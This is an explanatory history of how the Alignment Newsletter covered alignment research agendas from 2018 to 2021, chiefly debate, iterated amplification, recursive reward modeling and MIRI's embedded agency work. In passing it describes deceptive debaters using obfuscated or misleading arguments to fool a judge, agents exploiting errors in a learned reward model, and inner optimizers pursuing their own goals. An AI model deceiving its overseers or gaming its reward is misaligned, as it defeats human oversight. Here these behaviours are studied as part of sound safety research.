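# How the Alignment Newsletter covered and compared AI alignment research agendas, 2018 to 2021

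## How the newsletter worked and how it chose what to cover

The Alignment Newsletter was a digest of research on AI alignment that Rohin Shah wrote and edited from April 2018 to July 2022, weekly for most of that time. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. In April 2018 Shah summarized a post by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who counted a system as aligned if it was trying to do what people wanted, even if it made mistakes, such as misjudging when it may interrupt someone. A research agenda is a view of which problems researchers must solve to make advanced AI safe, and an approach to solving them.

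In 2018 the field had several such agendas and no good way to choose between them. The systems that worried researchers most did not exist yet, so nobody could test a proposal on one. Victoria Krakovna's *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* (2018) described the main division. Researchers who take the machine learning approach look for problems that they expect in advanced AI and can already study in current systems. Those who take the foundations approach start from the problems of a superintelligent AI and work out the theory from first principles. Machine learning researchers get feedback from experiments, but their solutions may not fit the very different systems of the future. Foundations researchers run less of that risk, though they have little to check their answers against.

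The machine learning camp was also divided. Some methods keep a human in the loop so that the system learns what people want, while others address a single problem, such as unwanted side effects. Organisations also had their own philosophies, and Shah covered the field one organisation at a time in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*. All of them drew on a very small pool of people. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah estimated that even if most technical and policy researchers had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 subscribers.

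### From reading list to newsletter

The newsletter started at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, where Shah was a PhD student. Someone at a seminar proposed that members take turns finding new papers and sharing them. Shah already had a system for this and offered to do it every week. After nearly two months of internal emails, he sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. By the second issue he had 141 subscribers. He later moved to DeepMind and kept writing the newsletter, with a note that the views were his own.

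Issues opened with highlights, the few items Shah most wanted researchers to read. The rest followed under headings for subfields, such as interpretability or learning human intent, and for policy, general progress in AI and news. Discussions of whole agendas mostly went under "Technical agendas and prioritization". A full entry had a summary followed by a separately labeled opinion. The label was "My opinion" at first, and carried the writer's name once other people wrote entries. Some items had a summary but no opinion, and many in the early issues had only a link.

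Everything also went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah considered the real product. He told readers that the weekly email was a "changelog" for it. Researchers could search the spreadsheet for a paper before deciding whether to read the original. He called the opinions "probably the key feature" of the newsletter because people write papers about ideas they already think are important, so readers need the view of a researcher who did not do the work. He recognized that his opinions could not provide this outside view when he covered his own posts.

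### Issue #13: horses and the paradigmatic gap

Issue #13, of 2 July 2018, is an example of the newsletter's format applied to a question relevant to every agenda. It has the highest reader score of any numbered issue in Shah's index on LessWrong, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). Its section on agendas began with a blog post by the computer scientist Jon Gauthier.

In *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, Gauthier (2018) sorted safety work by time horizon. Short-term work addresses the practical risks of deploying machine learning now, such as biased models. Mid-term work addresses future systems that are more powerful and more widely deployed than today's. Long-term work is theory about superintelligence. Many mid-term researchers assume that their solutions will still be useful when the really dangerous systems arrive, but Gauthier doubted this.

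The argument used the history of horses as an example. New York in the 1890s had more than 100,000 horses. Their manure dried into dust or washed through the streets in the rain, and flies spread typhoid from it. City horses survived fewer than three years of work on average, so carcasses also lay in the streets. A planner of the time could have proposed fewer horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or better ways of removing the waste. Gauthier would have voted for removing the waste. Then electric trolleys and cars replaced the horse, which ended the problem and left any work on it without value. Cars brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers instead, which Gauthier thought nobody in the horse era could have foreseen.

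AI researchers may therefore be working on problems that will vanish, and where a problem persists, their solutions may depend on techniques that engineers have since dropped. Gauthier listed nine features of current machine learning that might disappear, including reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), training a system before deploying it, and learning by small adjustments to a model's parameters. Gauthier expected most of the nine to be obsolete within decades but admitted this was only an intuition.

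Shah's summary took one paragraph. He kept the horses, left out the list of nine, and made the conclusion slightly stronger. Gauthier wrote that a shift "may make irrelevant" today's work, while Shah described it as "rendering the previous mid-term work useless". In the opinion that followed, Shah said that he worked almost entirely on mid-term safety, "not because I disagree with this argument, but in spite of it". He thought there was a good chance that a paradigm shift would make his work useless for aligning superintelligent AI. But he also thought that the work would matter a great deal if advanced AI came soon, and that researchers could most easily affect those futures. He did not know of another approach with a significantly better chance of being useful.

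So Shah accepted the argument but denied that it gave anyone a reason to change course. His conclusion depends on his low opinion of the alternatives, which a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would be unlikely to have shared. Gauthier had asked what research might survive a paradigm shift, and referred readers to an assessment of MIRI's theoretical work for one possible answer.

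At a conference in London that autumn, Krakovna and Jan Leike, both then at DeepMind, led a session on Gauthier's list. They scored each assumption from 1 to 10 on how heavily machine learning safety work relied on it and, separately, on how likely it was to hold for general AI. In an account of the session, Krakovna also responded to the analogy, arguing that someone in the age of carriages could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts, all of which carried over to cars. Leike added that one could have imagined super-fast horses and planned roads without pedestrians. Some worries would have proved unfounded, such as the effect of high speed on the human body, but Krakovna thought acting early was still worthwhile. Gauthier had used stop lights to make the opposite point, as a remedy that looked nothing like those of the horse era. That both sides could cite the same invention suggests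 that the analogy cannot settle much and that it is more useful to debate the list of assumptions.

Krakovna and Leike mostly agreed on that list. They relied strongly on reinforcement learning and would have been very surprised if general AI did not fit that framework. Much of their work was on designing good objectives, which does not depend on how a system learns. They also relied strongly on the assumption that an agent chooses from a discrete set of actions, the only such assumption they did not strongly expect to last. That assumption has held up better than they feared, since language models pick each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary. An audience member added a tenth assumption, that an agent is separate from its environment, which MIRI's work on embedded agency rejects. Krakovna thought that safety work relied on it a lot and that it was moderately likely to hold. Krakovna said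 these were quick judgments, and the two had interpreted some items on the list differently.

Richard Ngo wrote about the session this time, in Issue #31 in November 2018. He reported that the two had rated the assumptions, but he did not give any of the ratings or mention fast horses. In his opinion section, he said they had given few explanations for their views, and he urged other safety researchers to do the same exercise to find the cruxes behind their disagreements. Subscribers who read only the email learned that there was an answer to Gauthier, but they had to click through to read it.

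### Readers, hours and staff

A year after the first issue, the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Just over 50% of them opened a typical email, and 10 to 15% clicked on a link in it. The field was too small for most subscribers to have been alignment researchers, so Shah looked at a random sample of 25 names to see who they were. They included six researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, four members of the community concerned with such risks, and five people he could not easily identify.

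By April 2021, when Shah published a second retrospective, the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers, an open rate of about 39% and a click rate of about 4%. Opens had roughly doubled since 2019, from about 450 to about 950 per issue, but clicks had hardly changed. The percentages work out at some 90 to 130 people clicking in 2019 and about 100 in 2021. Shah gave several reasons for this, one being that his summaries now explained more, so readers had less need of the original. He had moved from "advertisements", which give a problem and a result so that readers can decide whether to go further, towards "explanations", which convey the main insight itself. A growing share of readers therefore probably saw only Shah's account of a paper. In a survey that spring, with 66 responses, the regular summaries scored 4.27 out of 5 and the opinions 3.95.

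Each issue took Shah about 15 hours in the first year. He would have spent some of that time reading papers anyway, so he estimated that the newsletter added 300 to 400 hours of work that year, about as much as he had spent on two research projects combined. Ngo volunteered in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. The newsletter still slipped to once every two weeks in the summer of 2019, and Shah called for contributors. That September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarizers, who had the option of being paid, and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt. The newsletter became weekly again. By 2021, more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote only occasionally, so Shah was again writing most of the text.

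### What Shah left out, and why

In 2019 Shah wrote that he often passed over good work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning associated with MIRI, because he found it hard to understand. Sparse coverage of that agenda in the newsletter is therefore poor evidence about its quality.

He also decided from the start not to publish strong critiques of particular pieces of research. If a paper or an agenda left him with a bad impression, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking with its authors would improve his impression. He also did not want to alienate people. He included strong critiques in a private version for CHAI and removed them from the public one. Mild praise in the newsletter is therefore hard to interpret, because he may have shared his real doubts only within CHAI.

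Shah worried most that nearly everyone in the field might come to hold a belief because they had all read it in the newsletter, each taking the others' agreement as further evidence. His example was his "general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm". The philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had popularized the idea of a superintelligence that pursues a fixed goal so powerfully that its makers must get the goal right the first time. Shah's opposition was clearest in *AN #80*, a special issue from January 2020. In it he summarized four conversations with researchers, including himself, who expected AI safety to be solved "by default", and reported that all four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk.

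Shah was not very worried. He argued that any single idea would get lost among so many, and that the paradigm he opposed still seemed common among researchers after a year of newsletters. The second argument is weak, because a view can lose support and still be common. Shah also got little correction from readers. Apart from one colleague, someone commented on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks. When a commenter on the EA Forum called the newsletter "a pretty prominent clearinghouse" for alignment research, Shah agreed that it had a strong amplifying effect on safety researchers.

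By 2021 the selection had narrowed. Shah's views had settled soon after the first retrospective, and he now chose articles partly for how well they agreed with his understanding of alignment. He wrote that other researchers would probably choose quite different articles, and the newsletter had become a worse guide to the field as a whole. He warned readers not to treat coverage as an evaluation of anyone's work. For example, incremental progress on learning from human feedback could be very important without being worth every alignment researcher's time to read about.

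Shah described his editorial practice in issue #149, in May 2021, calling it a habit rather than a commitment. An article had to present something conceptually new, with decent evidence that convinced him it was true, useful or worth considering. He still tried to cover almost every good article directly about alignment, but left much related work unsummarized. He chose highlights by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading them.

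A summary was supposed to contain only claims that the article's authors would agree with, and Shah often let them comment on a draft. But he usually cut claims he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article. He then normally stated his disagreement in the opinion, unless, for example, he had already done so in an earlier issue. A claim missing from a summary may therefore be one that he rejected.

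### The end of the newsletter

Shah promised in 2019 that if he ever decided to stop, he would continue the newsletter for another three months, but its ending was less orderly. After issue #171 in January 2022, no issue appeared for more than five months, although the newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers that May, according to the EA Forum's page *Alignment Newsletter*. In issue #172, which the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* dates to 5 July, Shah apologized, saying he had been busy and "a bit tired of writing it". He planned to resume but didn't promise weekly issues. Issue #173, on new language models from DeepMind, appeared on 21 July 2022 and is the last in Shah's index.

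## 2018 to 2020: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, three of the agendas that Shah covered in 2018, start from the same problem. Developers can train an AI from human feedback by rewarding the outputs that people prefer, but this only works if people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Few people can judge a program written in machine code, or predict what a new gene will do to an ecosystem years later. When people cannot tell, training rewards answers that sound plausible, whether or not they are true. All three agendas use AI to help people judge the outputs.

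### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate in May 2018. Two AI agents receive a question and take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend. If one agent deceives the judge, the other can win by exposing the deception, so honesty should be the best strategy. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) announced the idea along with a website where people could try the game.

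Irving and his co-authors supported the proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They modeled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can handle problems in the class NP by checking answers directly, because solutions to these problems are quick to check even if they are slow to find. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once may take exponential time, but checking a proposed route is quick. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

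The gain comes from the opponent's replies. A single answer x can establish a claim of the form ∃x φ(x), meaning that some x passes the judge's test φ. Two debaters can settle claims of the form ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … φ(x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where a good first move must hold up against every possible reply. The judge still checks only the end of one line of play, even though a game with two options at each of 20 steps has over a million possible endings.

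The three also ran an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a program trained to recognize digits from a few pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the agents could not lie about a pixel, and the judge was not a person, so the experiment could not test whether people recognize misleading arguments made in words.

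Shah covered debate in issues #5 and #6, on 7 and 14 May 2018. In *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (2018), he summarized a post by Vaniver, a LessWrong user who had played several games of debate on OpenAI's website. Vaniver became more optimistic about debate but worried that it succeeded only because these were toy examples. Shah, who had not played the game, wrote in his opinion section that he had at first found it "quite unintuitive" how a debate picks out one path in a tree of arguments, and that concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped.

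### Iterated amplification

In July 2018, Shah highlighted an FAQ on Christiano's research agenda in issue #13, but he didn't summarize it because it was long and covered so much. He explained the agenda in issue #30, when he summarized *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a paper by Christiano and colleagues. He reprinted the entry in a January 2019 issue.

The paper's example of a task that people can neither perform nor evaluate is designing a transit system. A person could split this into slightly easier questions, such as how many people travel between two districts, and hand each one to somebody else, who splits it again. Eventually the questions are easy enough to answer directly, and the answers can be combined on the way back up. In theory, this tree of people could supply a correct answer to train an AI on, but it would need far too many people. Iterated amplification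 replaces most of them with the AI itself:

1. A person splits a question into subquestions, once.
2. The current AI answers the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI learns to give that answer directly.
5. The process starts again with the improved AI and harder questions.

Christiano calls the first three steps amplification, because the person and the AI together can do more than the AI alone, though more slowly. The fourth is distillation, which makes the new ability fast again but somewhat lowers its quality. At first the AI's answers to most subquestions are nonsense, so the person's combined answers are too. But the AI has something to learn from as long as it and the person can together answer some questions that it can't answer alone. Christiano and colleagues also trained a model to predict how the person would split a question,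 which reduces human work. For tasks with a lot of background material, such as checking the safety of a rocket design, they let the person look at small pieces of the material at a time.

The researchers tested the method on simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A program, rather than a person, split up the tasks. Ordinary supervised learning trains a model on the correct answers. Iterated amplification matched its performance without those answers and needed only slightly more training steps. This is good evidence that the loop can get started and build on its own answers. However, the researchers chose tasks they already knew how to split, and nobody knows how to do the same for designing a transit system.

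Shah called the paper his "new favorite" explanation of iterated amplification as a way to produce a training signal, but warned that it left out much of Christiano's thinking because it explained only one method of training an AI with a more intelligent and better informed overseer.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* in November 2018. The newsletter covered the proposal in issues #34 and #79. The paper separates what an agent should achieve from how it achieves it. A user gives feedback on the agent's behavior, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts, and a reward model learns from this feedback what the user wants. The agent then practices by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring its attempts. The user has to recognize a good result but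 does not need to know how to produce one.

When a task is too hard to judge unaided, the user gets help from agents already trained this way. Agent A₁ learns from the user's feedback, then helps the user evaluate agent A₂, which helps with A₃, and so on. Suppose the user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the helpers in the same way.

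Leike and colleagues assume that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. In earlier experiments with Atari games, agents that trained against a fixed reward model learned to exploit its mistakes. Their scores from the reward model rose while their real game scores collapsed. Continued feedback can correct such mistakes, but the DeepMind team still thought this might be the approach's greatest weakness. The helpers may also overlook one aspect of the novel, and the new agent may then do anything with that aspect. The team did not know whether small errors in one agent would grow into larger errors in the next.

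In January 2019, Shah thought recursive reward modeling would also be useful if advanced AI took the form of many bounded services, because it would let people specify more accurately what each service should do.

### How different were the three?

Krakovna announced the DeepMind paper on LessWrong, under the username Vika, in *New safety research agenda* (2018). The commenter Wei Dai asked what it added to Christiano's work. Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively. Wei Dai was glad that Christiano's agenda would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind was probably not going to offer a more promising approach, or at least one whose chances of success were independent of Christiano's.

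Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure." His team had understood amplification to mean imitating an expert's reasoning, which they considered quite different from their own idea. Recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation of the agent's task, not the task itself. But Leike now understood Christiano's framework to be so broad that it included debate and even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and he could not see what it excluded.

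Christiano replied that iterated amplification was indeed a very general framework, covering any method that alternates between making an agent more capable and training an efficient agent to match the result. His case for its safety works like a proof by induction, starting from an aligned system and requiring that neither amplification nor distillation destroys alignment. For distillation, the overseer also has to be smart enough relative to the agent in training. Christiano expected one of the two steps to contain almost all the difficulty. He agreed that recursive reward modeling fitted the framework, though he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. Debate did not fit, but he and Irving believed debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

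Shah made the same comparison in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020. He described recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification, because teams of people and agents learn to evaluate harder and harder tasks and reinforcement learning does the distillation. He didn't count debate as one, because it doesn't alternate between increasing capability and increasing efficiency. But debate and iterated amplification both aim for the answer that an exponentially large tree of people with limited time would reach, so they probably succeed or fail together. By default, the review presents positions as their authors would. This passage closely follows what Christiano had written 14 months earlier, so it is weak evidence that anyone had reached the same conclusion independently.

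Shah added his own view that solving just one part of Christiano's agenda "would achieve a lot of the value of the full agenda". This part was to train a second AI to search for situations in which the first stops deferring to people, so that developers could train this behavior away. With iterated amplification, the searching AI would ideally be smarter than its target and already aligned. Without it, the two would be about equally capable and there would probably be no worst-case guarantee, but Shah thought this might still be good enough.

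### Factored cognition

Debate and amplification may succeed or fail together because both rely on factored cognition, the hypothesis that a giant tree of people, each with limited time and information, can perform arbitrarily complex tasks. Amplification checks individual points in the tree, where a person combines the answers to a few subquestions. Debate checks one path from the top of the tree to the bottom, ideally the one the debaters most disagree about.

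The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* reports that skeptics doubted whether every task can be divided in this way. Some tasks seem to require a person to hold a great deal in mind at once, or to have an "inexplicable" flash of insight. The people in the tree could get around this by acting as parts of a computer and blindly executing a program. The tree could then calculate anything, but nobody in it would understand the calculation, so there would be no reason to expect the result to be aligned.

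Supporters replied that people often use a rule of thumb simply because it works. A tree of people could do the same, and could adopt other agents' insights without being able to explain them. This reply answers the objection about what the tree can do but weakens the argument for trusting it. A person who accepts an insight because of its track record has not checked the reasoning behind it, and may not notice when it stops working.

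Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, tested a small version of the hypothesis with people and no machine learning. Participants evaluated arguments for claims about movie reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and never the review itself. Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments on 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants exposed some of the false claims by identifying an implausible step. However, even the deepest version of the trees had only 4.2 steps on average, so the experiment was a long way from testing arbitrarily complex tasks. A commenter on Owain Evans's LessWrong post about the experiment found the results inconclusive and could not find any later update from Ought.

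### Debates between people

Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, worked with Christiano on a more direct test of debate, in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Shah covered these experiments in issue #86, in early 2020. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) reports that when dishonest debaters could write freely, they did well by avoiding precise answers and steering the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument. The researchers therefore had debaters pick one claim in each round and argue only about that claim in the next. The judge decided the whole debate on the last claim, which was supposed to be very narrow.

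Debaters found ways around this, and the researchers kept adding rules. A dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together gave a false impression, so the rules let the opponent challenge the overall implication. A debater could also say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. The copy has no information about the later debate, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning.

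Obfuscated arguments were harder to deal with. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a dishonest debater who gives a long argument for a false answer. The argument contains a few bad steps, but neither debater knows which they are, so the honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge can't easily distinguish the two cases, because almost every step looks right in both. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 30 at random has a 3% chance of finding it.

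Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to show that it has smaller prime factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no such factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to say reliably which. A judge might still notice that testing is much easier than factoring, so Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular case to be a problem. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, including one about icebergs, and these arguments looked no different from honest ones.

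The problem also undermines the comparison with PSPACE, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano wrote that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, where one party supplies a complete proof and the judge checks it using random choices. MA is close to NP, so most of debate's theoretical advantage disappears. They called their earlier hope "overly optimistic" and pointed out that experts often know things from experience that they cannot turn into an argument a layperson could check. Skeptics of factored cognition had already raised this objection, and experiments now supported it.

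In *AN #132: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), Shah agreed that the problem looked challenging, but he did not know whether to expect it in practice. He thought it also affected iterated amplification, since a person might happen to split a question in a way that hides a mistake. He thought researchers should be able to address the problem with whatever techniques they use to make AI systems robust, though he said he was "very confused" and wanted more work on it. He did not explain how those techniques would find an error that neither debater can locate.

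Leike, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, did not understand why the problem of obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He had never seen a good reason to believe that any of the three methods would scale indefinitely. He wanted AI that could help with alignment research, and he did not expect the problem to be a big obstacle to that for some time. Barnes and Christiano had set a much higher standard, which was to learn anything that a model knows.

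### Later work

At OpenAI, Leike continued to argue for recursive reward modeling as a way to extend training from human feedback to tasks that are hard to evaluate. Researchers at Anthropic took up debate between AIs with a human moderator. The speaker in a talk about that work, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, hoped people would rely on an AI's answer only if it rested on reasoning that a human had fully understood.

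Shah was later the lead author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses the term "amplified oversight" for AI assistance that lets people judge an output as well as if they understood all the AI's reasons for it. Debate is one of the methods it considers.

Irving moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, where he and his colleagues worked out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) present debate as a way for one superhuman system to point out flaws in another's work. According to their summary, debate could give an AI the right training objective if researchers also had good human input, guarantees that training explores enough possible behavior, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Researchers still lacked that solution more than four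 years after *Debate update*.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial one a month later, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof requires arguments to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. That condition may be hard to meet in cases like the physics debates, where even the honest arguments had many steps and an error in any one could overturn them.

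## 2018 and 2019: MIRI's theoretical agendas and Drexler's AI services

Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all depend on training a system, checking what it does and correcting it. Many researchers at MIRI expected this to fail for an AI much smarter than its makers, and wanted a theory of how such an AI would reason before anyone built one. The need for that theory depends largely on what kind of system advanced AI will be, because errors are more dangerous in a single agent that pursues one objective as hard as it can than in a collection of limited tools.

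### The case for theory in issue #13

Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, summarized three posts that argued for mathematical work on alignment. In one, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, wrote that scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and mathematicians at telling 99.99% from 100%. Garrabrant did not conclude that the world needs scientists more than mathematicians for AI safety, even though being 99.99% sure that an AI is safe would be a huge success. He would have drawn that conclusion if the threat were an asteroid or a plague.

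He made an exception for AI in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) because optimization searches through many options and picks an extreme one. For example, if a computer draws one random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the number exceeds 4 with probability p ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000, which is small enough to ignore. If the computer instead makes a million draws and keeps the largest, that number almost certainly exceeds 4, because the probability that none of the draws does is (1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−31.7, or about 2 in 100 trillion.

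Strong optimization also magnifies small errors in the target. Suppose you pick the number furthest from 0.499 out of a set of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten numbers, your pick is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. With a million, it is almost certainly near 1, because about 2,000 of them lie above 0.998 and are further away than any number near 0 can be. If the target were 0.501 instead, your pick from the million would almost certainly be near 0. Garrabrant wanted the kind of deep formal understanding that people have of steam engines and rockets. He did not demand certainty that an AI is safe, which he called an impossibly high standard.

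Shah's opinion began, "I think I agree with this post?" He accepted the argument as it applied to a superintelligence vastly smarter than people. But he pointed out that people also optimize against each other, and that they keep each other in check fairly well without a deep understanding of how humans work. He wondered whether this could continue as AI systems gradually became more powerful. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that software needs the same kind of protection against human attackers as against a superintelligence, and that the main difference is how bad a failure would be. Shah agreed, and traced his hesitation to an intuition, which he couldn't yet justify, that the AI systems people deploy won't look like a single agent optimizing for particular preferences.

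The same intuition shaped his response to Alex Zhu's *Another take on agent foundations* (2018). Zhu considered an AI that repeatedly improves itself and must keep its goals as it does so. He thought it would need "zero-shot reasoning", the ability to prove, under reasonable assumptions, that a plan will work the first time. Looking hard for problems with a change and going ahead if it found none would not be enough. An AI with a powerful form of zero-shot reasoning could observe Earth for one day and then build a spacecraft that lands on Mars. Zhu used the need for this ability to explain why MIRI worked on problems such as logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one hasn't had time to prove.

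Shah objected that this argument assumes that the AI maximizes a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and that a bad change is likely to alter that function at random. He expected a fault in a real system to make it worse at its job, but not to make it kill everyone. He thought the AI would still be competent enough to notice the damage and undo the change. His evidence was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that had begun to beat amateurs at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2018) reported that the code behind those wins had several bugs, including one that gave the system a large negative reward for reaching level 25.

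The bug supports only half of Shah's argument. The system stayed competent, but it also beat good players before its developers fixed the bug, which shows that strong performance can hide a serious mistake. Shah made this point in the highlights of the same issue, where he called the bug "Not encouraging for safety."

In the comments on his post, Zhu said he worried less about random changes than about "daemons", processes inside an AI that pursue goals of their own. Shah answered that daemons would need separate research. Even Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction with strong mathematical guarantees, can produce them. Another commenter mentioned Eurisko, an early program that modified itself and sometimes broke so badly that its programmer had to restart it. Shah thought a general AI would be careful enough to test changes on a copy of itself first, while Zhu and the other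 commenter doubted that it would know when to be careful. But Zhu later conceded that zero-shot reasoning would probably not help much with the first general AI, which weakens the case for working on it early.

The third post set out Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligence. Its main tool is the regret bound. Regret is the reward an agent misses by having to learn:

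Regret(T) = (expected reward of the best policy over T steps) − (expected reward of the agent over T steps)

A regret bound is a theorem that limits how large this difference can get. If regret grows no faster than √T, for example, the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T, and the agent eventually does almost as well as if it had known its environment from the start. Kosoy proposed defining alignment in the same way. The AI would follow some protocol to learn what people value, and a theorem would limit how much people lose because the AI did not know their values at first.

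Shah saw two motives for this agenda: people might get only one chance to align a powerful AI, and the stakes are so high that they should aim for great reliability in any case. He gave the one-chance scenario a low probability and, partly because it also seemed much less tractable, mostly ignored it. He agreed about the stakes but thought that reaching Kosoy's level of rigor would take much longer "than the time we actually have". These disagreements made it hard for him to judge the agenda itself.

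Whether people can learn from failed attempts came up again in *AN #80*, where Shah summarized Christiano's views. Machine learning researchers expected to try many things until something worked, while MIRI expected trial and error to yield only solutions that appear to work. Experiments cannot easily settle this disagreement, because a solution that only appears to work looks like a real one until it fails.

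### Embedded agency

Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski described the problems behind this work in a series of posts in late 2018, which Shah summarized in issues #31 and #32 that November. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the paper version of the posts. Standard theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. The player can model the whole game and doesn't have to consider how it will affect the player's brain. A real agent is part of the world, smaller than it, and built from pieces that follow the same physical laws as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the resulting problems into four clusters: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

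Their example for decision theory is an agent that must choose between $5 and $10. It knows its own program and how the environment pays out. The program searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that $5 pays more, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure seems sensible. Let S be the sentence "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0."

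1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so what S says about taking $5 is true.
3. The agent does not take $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true, so what S says about taking $10 is true as well.
4. The agent can follow these steps itself, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes $5.

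The agent's reasoning is logically valid, but ordinary logic gives no useful meaning to "if I took $10" for an agent that will not take it. Probability theory has a similar gap, because calculating what to expect given an action requires dividing by that action's probability, which is zero if the agent will not take it. Making the agent occasionally choose at random avoids dividing by zero, but the agent then learns what happens when it is forced to take an action, which may differ from what happens when it chooses freely.

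Shah introduced his opinion as "Ramblings about topics I haven't thought about much." He doubted that there is one correct way to reason about actions not taken. People can imagine taking the $10 but can't imagine that 2 + 2 = 3, and they disagree about what would happen if a country legalized drugs. He suggested that people rely on causal models of some parts of the world and that their disagreements are about those models. He admitted that this did not resolve his confusion about how to make good decisions in general.

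The cluster on world-models starts from the fact that an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it, so all its hypotheses may be false. For example, if an agent playing rock-paper-scissors predicts its opponent's move and picks the winning reply, an opponent who foresees this will play something else and make the prediction wrong. Shah, with the same warning as before, named this as one of the problems that confused him most. He thought an agent might at least learn from experience which decision procedures work well, but he saw no clear way to deal with false models even approximately, and he knew from machine learning that they can lead to very bad results.

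Robust delegation is about building or becoming a more capable agent that keeps the original goals. The weaker agent cannot predict the stronger one, and strong optimization magnifies any mistake in the goals passed on. Shah wrote that this was much closer to the problem he usually thought about, but that his thoughts would take a while to untangle. He did not assess the post.

Subsystem alignment deals with conflicts inside an agent. An agent that searches for a good solution may find one that is itself an optimizer with a different goal, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who care about other things. Shah agreed "quite strongly" that such inner optimizers were likely and could be catastrophic, but he did not accept that every part of an agent would pursue long-term goals. He pointed out that writing the newsletter was one of his own subgoals, yet he did not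 keep rechecking every word until he sent the email.

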